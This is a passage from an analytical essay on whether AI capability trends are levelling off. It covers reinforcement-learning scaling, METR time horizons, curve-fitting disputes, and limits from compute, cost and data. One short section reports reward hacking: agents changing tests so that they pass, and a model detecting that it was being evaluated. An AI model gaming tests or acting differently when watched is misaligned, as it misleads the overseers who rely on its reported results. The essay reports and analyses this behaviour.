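OpenAI's models improved much faster than this at first. Going from GPT-4o to o3 took 11 months, a gain of about 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. But OpenAI was starting from very little reinforcement learning, so the first large increases took little compute.

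### What ten times the compute buys

In an October 2025 essay, Toby Ord, whose half-life model of agents came up earlier, used OpenAI's o1 graphs to estimate how much computation progress requires. Raising the contest score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much reasoning, or roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase therefore raised the score by about 30 percentage points for reasoning and 15 for reinforcement learning.

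In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had increased both kinds of compute another tenfold for o3 and still saw clear gains. It also reported that outside experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

The most expensive test of that period used the first version of ARC. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet's report that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute went mainly into more attempts at each puzzle.

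| What increased | Increase | Result | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's thinking | about 100 times | 20% to 80% on a maths contest | 30 points |
| o1's reinforcement learning | about 10,000 times | 20% to 80% on a maths contest | 15 points |
| Both, from o1 to o3 | about 10 times each | 142.5 to 149 on AECI | 6.5 index points |
| o3's attempts | 172 times | 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC version 1 | 5 points |

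The rows use different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Percentage-point gains shrink near the top of any test, which helps explain why the ARC row looks the worst. Using 172 times the compute cut o3's failure rate nearly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but that is still a lot of extra compute for the improvement.

### A ceiling for one recipe

Pretraining had scaling laws from 2020, but for years nobody had a comparable formula for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that was learning to solve maths problems. They measured its pass rate R on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and found that an S-curve fitted better than a power law:

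R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- **C** is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and **R₀** is the starting pass rate.
- **A** is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- **C_mid** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the curve rises.

For Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, a run makes 10% of its total gain by the time compute reaches a third of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. Most of the gain therefore comes from a roughly tenfold increase in compute around C_mid, and further increases add little. To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

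This is the best example of a real S-curve in language model training. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, well below a perfect score of 1.0, so a lack of unsolved test problems does not explain why the curve flattens.

But the formula holds for a fixed model, fixed data and a fixed recipe, and the ceiling, A, moved when these changed. For example, the computers that write attempts and the ones that update the weights round numbers slightly differently, which corrupts the training signal. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers fixed this and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so the lower figure was not the limit of reinforcement learning. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02.

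| Raised the ceiling | Mostly changed the speed |
|---|---|
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates | How to average the updates over attempts and problems |
| More precise numbers in the final layer | How to rescale the advantages |
| Larger batches of problems | Letting the model keep writing attempts while training updates it |
| Room for longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | |
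| A larger model | |

The division is less clear than it looks in the table. When Khatri and colleagues removed components one at a time from their finished recipe, most versions ended up near the same ceiling, and the precision fix no longer made much difference for the small model. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress and gave better results only later, so a laboratory that judged by short runs would reject them.

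Model size matters most for long-term progress. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher performance ceiling and passed the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the small model used. Performance can therefore keep improving with better base models, even though it levels off within each training run.

It is still unclear how high the newest curves go. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis, in which each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Both fitted almost perfectly, because the plateau appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Extrapolations to as much as twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. That is a short range, and Khatri and colleagues never extrapolated by more than about three times, so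 neither paper's results can be used to predict what a hundredfold increase would do.

### Ord's objection about cost

Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because the starting amount was so small. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for it, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Setting pretraining at 100 units shows what happens when a developer keeps multiplying by ten:

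| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 104 | |
| 37.5 | 138 | 1.3 times |
| 375 | 475 | 3.5 times |
| 3,750 | 3,850 | 8.1 times |

Ord argues that labs have already made the increases in this table that required relatively little compute. By xAI's account, Grok 4, from July 2025, already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that level would require several times the compute of the entire training run.

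He also objects that the method gets very little information from each attempt. Checking whether an answer is right yields at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, which in pretraining would have given 10,000 separate corrections. This is a sound explanation of why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but it leaves out that the one bit is about whether the answer works, while most of the 10,000 corrections are about a writer's choice of words.

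Longer thinking has a different cost problem, because it adds to the cost of every use of the model. Ord thinks that most of the gains from early reasoning models came from longer thinking, and he has since pointed out that some agents now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. OpenAI's account of o3 is evidence against attributing the gains to longer thinking alone, since o3 did better than o1 at equal cost and speed because training had improved what the model did with each token.

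If reinforcement learning had been a one-off boost, progress should have slowed again once the easy increases ran out. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of gain on the ECI doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. He asks whether both doublings happened simply because the companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. In each case the faster rate lasted, which suggests a continuing source of progress rather than a one-off boost. However, better pretraining helped to sustain the faster rate in 2026, so Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning alone.

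Ord's cost argument is good evidence that the early rate of scaling could not last. It is weaker evidence about future ability because it assumes a fixed training recipe and base model, and changing these changed the scaling curve in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

### New abilities or better odds?

A deeper doubt is that reinforcement learning may add no ability at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and visual puzzles. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, that is

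pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models won when they had one attempt. When k was large, the base models won.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never, so its average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. Given 100 attempts, however, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still never solves the second, so training has made the model more reliable on a narrower range of problems.

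Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that the base model sets the limit. This is plausible given how advantages work, since the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail.

Several replies weaken the conclusion:

- *Longer training may change the result.* Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours on varied tasks led a model with 1.5 billion weights to solution strategies beyond its base model's.
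- *The order of the problems may matter.* *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model past its base. A model that first masters easier problems may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and then it has something to learn from.
- *Many attempts reward luck.* If a contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing gets 23% of them right within 256 tries. This can't explain the results on code, where a guess rarely passes.

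Saying that a solution was "already in" the base model is also not very informative, because softmax gives every token some probability, so the model could produce any possible text, including proofs that nobody has found. If a problem needs ten steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will solve it about 35% of the time. For anyone who wants the answer, it makes no difference whether this is called better odds or a new ability.

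Yue and colleagues' finding is still a useful warning about the short training runs of the time, which seem to have strengthened patterns of reasoning the models already had. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns. A company can therefore pay for very long reasoning once and train a cheaper model on the best results.

### When nobody can mark the answer

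All the curves above come from tasks whose results can be checked quickly and exactly, as many in mathematics and programming can. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much since 2024 on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Developers can use a second model to grade such work against written criteria, but the model in training then learns to produce what the grader scores highly, which is not always good work.

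Even exact checks can be badly designed. An agent rewarded for passing tests may change the tests if that is easier than doing the task. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and Kaplan warns that a flaw in the rewards of just one can make a model prioritize its score over the task. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

Kaplan uses this to argue against limiting only pretraining, which would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested. Anthropic also has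 a commercial interest in which limits governments choose. Faulty rewards are a problem whether or not he is right about limits, and the problem grows with the amount of optimisation.

Slow feedback is harder to fix. A proof checker can test 16 attempted proofs in seconds, but finding out which of 16 business plans was best could take years, and by then the model that wrote them would be out of date.

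## Do the capability trends bend?

METR measures AI agents by how long their tasks would take a person. This measure can be applied to both a proof and a business plan, even though they differ in how quickly anyone can check them. People on both sides of the levelling argument cite METR's chart of the results more than any other.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, such as looking up a fact, writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks METR was using by early 2026. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. METR had too few usable attempts for 29% of the tasks, so an expert set the time instead.

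Each agent then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which p is one half.

With α = 6 and β = 1, for example, an agent's horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. It would complete 88% of 16-minute tasks but only 12% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. All of these times are how long a person would take, and the agent itmight finish in five minutes or run all night.

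The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). The doubling time over the whole period was now 196 days, and growth since 2024 looked much faster.

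### A sigmoid through fifteen models

The most direct challenge to the straight line came in February 2026 from Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, two of whom work at its Wharton School. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to the horizons h by date d:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

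The inflection point of the fitted sigmoid was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but placed its inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts. In it, the quality of the base model and the quality of its reasoning multiply:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

When base ability and reasoning are both modelled as sigmoids, base ability has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, the long exponential is partly an illusion, because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as base models levelled off. If each technology can multiply the horizon by ten before it levels off, together they can multiply it by a hundred, in what looks like one smooth trend.

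They compared the fits by mean squared error. The errors are plausible only if the horizons were measured in minutes, since the longest horizon in the data was under three hours. The last column below shows the square root of each error, which is the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit minimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in the horizon itself | 27 | 5 minutes |
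| Two parts, both sigmoids | Error in predicting success on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both splines | Error in predicting success on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponentials | Error in predicting success on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The gap between 27 and 340 mostly reflects the scoring. All five curves were judged on squared error in minutes, but only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise it. METR's line minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Squared error in minutes gives far more weight to strong models. Predicting five minutes for a model with a one-minute horizon is a fivefold miss but adds only 16 to the squared error, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256.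 The models from before 2024, which had horizons of a few minutes at most, therefore hardly affect the sigmoid, and the last few points determine where it bends.

The bottom row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. A two-part exponential can match METR's curve almost exactly if its reasoning term shrinks towards zero. It scored 2,875, but would have scored no worse than 340 if it had been fitted to the same errors.

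Ge and colleagues also calculated every error in the table in-sample, on the same points they had used to fit the curve. They acknowledge this, and add that their own models have more parameters and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

Their mathematical argument has a weakness they don't discuss. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids first grows exponentially and then plateaus. But the percentage growth rate of such a product can only fall, because each sigmoid's percentage growth rate falls from the start, while the growth of METR's horizons sped up in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because its reasoning term switches on only for reasoning models, but the theorem covers a simpler model that cannot.

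### What the next models did

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025, and just under two hours for Grok 4, released in July. With an inflection in June, the fitted ceiling must be between three and four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours. Cotra was already using that figure in mid-January, so the single sigmoid was out of date before Ge and colleagues published it. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower end is well above the sigmoid's ceiling.

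Cotra, who works at METR, was also too cautious. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised that to 24 hours in her January forecast, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. By early March, she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

The two-part model is harder to refute because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. METR's old chart cannot test it, because by then the tasks were too short to measure the agents reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and the chart stopped in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided for the same reason. Few of the tasks took a person more than a day, and the longest ones were the most likely to have guessed times.

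### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a fairer comparison, fitting eight curves to each of four capability measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

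Unlike the Wharton study, Epoch judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three of the measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test did not establish whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

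WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. If that is the reason, the speed-up is partly specific to the kinds of work that labs train for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

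None of the eight curves in the contest can flatten towards a ceiling, so it was not a direct test of an S-curve. Most of the curves can only be straight or bend upwards. The two that join or pair straight lines could have shown a slowdown if the later line had been shallower, but on three measures it was much steeper. This is good evidence that progress had not levelled off by early 2026.

A simpler look at the ECI gives a similar result. Epoch AI dates the speed-up on that index to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154, give or take a few points. Claude Fable 5, released by July 2026, scores 162. That eight-point gain took at most eight and a half months, a rate of at least 11 points a year, compared with about 17 a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro. Given the error bars, the pace may have held or dropped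 somewhat, but it stayed well above zero.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal version of the index. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), the assessment found that progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence could be read in more than one way.

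### METR's new tasks

On 20 November METR replaced the chart that had reached its limit. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. They also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

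The new set adds some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some require judgment and give no quick feedback on whether the work is going well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

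According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with "none useful". The bar may be lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to adopt it, or METR's assessment may have been distorted by the time of the second retelling. Either way, models are weak at this work but have been improving.

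Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on tasks that require judgment to remain difficult to establish. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't give a doubling time, and an expert needs an afternoon to grade each attempt, while a scoring program needs a second. So the steep trend is well supported only for work that a program can check. Models have improved on tasks that require judgment, but without a measured rate of improvement we can't tell whether it is slowing.

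Time horizons already differed between fields in July 2025, when METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found horizons of roughly one to three hours or more in mathematics, science questions and programming, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, so no single horizon describes AI as a whole.

### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

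Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between test tasks and real work discredits the chart as a forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about agents doing research work for their own staff. He calculates that, at 80% success, the horizon expected from a model's ECI score is 33 times the one OpenAI sees internally and 41 times the one Google sees. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available anywhere on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes.

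One side of this comparison is an estimate. METR had no reliable 80% horizons for the newest models, so Naam converted ECI scores into hours, which turns a small error in the score into a large error in hours. The factor of 133 also mixes two gaps because it compares one company's agents with the frontier of the whole industry, while the factor of 33 compares like with like.

Even so, conversion alone can't explain a thirtyfold gap, and OpenAI agrees with the general point. Newsroom America reports that the company found models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to check.

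Naam's second claim is that the internal horizon is growing far more slowly than the forecasts. Here the choice of 80% matters a great deal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
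| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the task length they could handle at the March level of success more than doubled in seven months.

METR's formula turns these four numbers into rough horizons, if each band stands for its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
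|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Two points per curve is the minimum needed to fit one, and the 80% figures lie well outside the bands used to calculate them. But the 16-minute figure is close to Naam's 12, and the table shows how he and METR can both be right. OpenAI's internal horizon doubled about every five months at 50% success, faster than METR's original trend, but barely moved at 80%.

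Agents' success at OpenAI depends only weakly on a task's length. They fail at many short tasks too, so the difficulty evidently comes from something else. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some requests may also be impossible as written, or need a decision that only the researcher can make. If that were true of 15% of them, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

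Staff also change what they ask agents to do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents were taking on increasingly complex work, including some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If people assign harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate on those tasks will understate the improvement.

Naam is right that a horizon of 26 hours doesn't mean a model can reliably do a day's work. An employer who needs an 80% success rate has seen much less progress this year than the chart suggests. But his figures don't show that ability has levelled off, because ability measured at a 50% success rate in the same workplace is climbing quickly.

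### How solid are the hours?

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis without assuming that the human times are exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

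The two results are consistent. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and correcting them moves the line on a logarithmic chart up without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with the length of the task can make the line steeper or flatter. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to better engineers, a possibility ErnestScribbler raises and METR's public data cannot rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

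Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion. They let a task's difficulty for AI depend on the time it takes humans in whatever way fitted best, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes, was near the bottom of this range. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may be due to models passing through it, although the ECI also sped up that year and does not use human times. Beyond 30 minutes the relation is close to what METR assumes, so the distortion can't explain the growth of 2025 and 2026.

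*How to game the METR plot* raises the possibility that models score higher because they were trained on similar tasks. At the time of writing, only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours. The public list of task descriptions doesn't show which 14 these were, but most of the listed tasks of about that length were security puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which companies already train for. With 14 tasks, solving one more raises the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points, so ordinary training on security puzzles would lift a developer's point on the chart without any cheating. This may well have inflated some time horizons in 2025. It is less likely to explain the whole trend, which also appears in tests that METR did not design.

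Longer runs could also inflate time horizons. METR's calculation ignores how long an agent takes and how many tokens it uses, so if newer agents work for longer, part of the growth comes from spending more on each attempt. In that case the successes are still real, but the curve for a fixed budget would be flatter. That curve would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to replace an engineer's hour with an agent's.

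Capability has no natural unit, so the shape of a trend depends on the scale. The same models make a fairly straight line on the ECI and an exponential in hours, because each extra index point goes with a roughly constant percentage gain in horizon. Neither shape is the true one, since any steady improvement can be drawn as a line, an exponential or an S by choosing the right axis. Hours at least mean something outside the test, but so would price, and OpenAI found that the pay for a set of freelance programming jobs did not predict whether a model could do them. A claim that progress has "gone exponential" therefore means little without a named scale. A bend is more informative, provided that the scale stayed the same before and after it, and the clearest one in these data is the upward bend of 2024.

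### Putting Lindy's Law to the test

Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten gives the Wharton sigmoid first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame". Third place goes to the United Nations, which repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level out, but they kept falling. Alexander objects that people cite the truism that every exponential ends as though they could use it to predict when. He argues that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level should either present a model of what will stop it or, if they regard AI as a black box, accept Lindy's Law as the default.

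He introduces the law with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else might well expect the second to erupt in the next hour but should not expect the first to, because it would be a strange coincidence to arrive at the end of a 100,000-year wait.

The formula follows from that intuition. Suppose we come across a trend of age T at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction u of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its total life is T/u, so it lasts at least t more years if T/u is greater than T + t, which has probability T/(T + t). The 22% chance that the trend ends within two years is one minus this probability, with t = 2.

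Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median of this distribution, and its mean is infinite.

We can test the rule by applying it to earlier years of AI. In 2020, when the trend was one year old, the rule would have given it a 1-in-7 chance of reaching age seven. It did reach seven, so the rule was, if anything, too pessimistic. In February 2026, the rule gave a 90% chance that growth in horizons would last until November, and it did, although the Wharton sigmoid had predicted that growth would already be fading by then.

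That is only one trend, though, and people are discussing it because it survived. OpenAI's pretraining loss fits the rule less well. Counting from 2019, it had been falling for four years when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Under the rule, the chance of the decline ending within a year was 20%, but it stalled almost immediately and for nearly three years. One event with a 20% chance doesn't refute the rule. A proper test would need a large set of trends chosen before anyone knew how they ended, whereas a list of slowdowns that failed to arrive includes only trends that continued.

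The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People start arguing about whether a trend will last once it has become spectacular or expensive, and one that has become expensive may be closer to its end than its age suggests.

The 22% is also easy to misread as the chance of a plateau. Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up, as METR's trend did in 2024. By his own reasoning, the chance of a plateau within two years should then be lower than 22%, unless one counts the trend as starting in 2024. In that case, the chance of some change is about even, and the rule gives no indication of whether it would be a speed-up or a slowdown.

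Alexander offers the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. Outsiders do know something about what drives AI progress, since they can count data centres and estimate what they cost.

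## What could slow progress from here?

AI progress depends on compute, data and ideas. The gains from compute and ideas multiply. If a company trains with four times the compute, and better methods get three times as much out of each operation, the result is roughly what the old methods would have produced with twelve times the compute. Researchers call this product effective compute.

Our World in Data reported on 2 December that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, has therefore been growing about twelvefold a year. If one factor slowed, the other would still grow, though how much depends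 on whether better ideas themselves require more compute.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia was between chip generations and had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Google's chips showed no lull, and Broadcom, which produces them, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

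Even if chip production stopped growing, total computing power would keep rising. With 2.5-fold yearly growth, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of the total. If factories repeated that year's output every year and nobody retired old chips, the total would grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third.

The leading companies' computing power has also grown faster than the world's supply, because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A company's share can't keep growing forever. If a company with 10% of the world's compute grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in about five years.

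Electricity is a more local problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has been improving by roughly 40% a year. Even if no site could get more power, the largest could still increase its computing capacity at about that rate by replacing its chips.

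Large data centres are hard to build on schedule. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that 30% to 50% of those due to open in 2026 will be late or cancelled. It also cites a US government laboratory's forecast that data centres will use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

### Who pays

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and the infrastructure behind it between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in early October, so its compute spending was about 60% of its revenue. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $1 trillion in two years to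 keep the same ratio.

In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the *immediate* obstacle. But Epoch's June analysis showed that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or use up savings.

Raffel's argument for a slowdown rests on cost alone. He compares language models to airliners, which stopped getting faster after the Boeing 747 because few passengers would pay for supersonic flight. Training costs for leading models rise about fivefold a year, and leaked documents suggest that OpenAI spent roughly $10 billion on training. Three more years at that rate would raise the cost to $1.25 trillion, about 4% of the US economy. Raffel doubts that most users would notice the improvement, since people don't need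 a model that can disprove a conjecture for requests like a taco recipe.

His argument is plausible for recipes, but customers are not yet behaving as if they are satisfied. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. This demand helps companies pay for chips, but chips that are serving customers can't be used for research.

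### If compute growth halves

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how slower growth in compute would affect pretraining loss. The estimate starts from Chinchilla, whose loss is 1.9739 with the corrected constants, and divides extra compute evenly between a larger model and more text. At 4.3-fold growth a year, compute doubles every 5.7 months. If doubling took twice as long, 11.4 months, compute would grow only 2.07-fold a year.

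| Year | Fall in loss at 4.3-fold growth | Fall in loss at 2.07-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The first year's fall in loss is almost halved, and reaching any given loss takes exactly twice as long. The loss doesn't plateau, but the yearly fall shrinks in both columns, as it always does under this formula.

If better methods keep adding their 2.8-fold gain each year, the first year's fall shrinks by only a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.042. That assumes researchers could find the same improvements with less compute for experiments, which is doubtful. The 4.3-fold rate is also uncertain, because about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, according to Our World in Data. Among the models with a figure, GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

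### The stock of human text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are good enough for training, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use it all between 2026 and 2032.

A simple projection falls within that range. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If training sets grow with the square root of compute, they double roughly every year, and 36 trillion becomes 300 trillion in about three years, in early 2028. Companies that train small models for longer than the formula's optimum would reach 300 trillion sooner.

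Repetition stretches the supply. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained hundreds of models in 2023, with up to 9 billion weights, and found that four passes over the same text were almost as good as four times as much new text. After r extra passes, their fitted formula values a text at about

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

fresh copies. Four passes count as 3.7 copies and sixteen as 10.6, and no number of passes can ever be worth more than 16.4. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition, however, so this does not multiply their 300 trillion.

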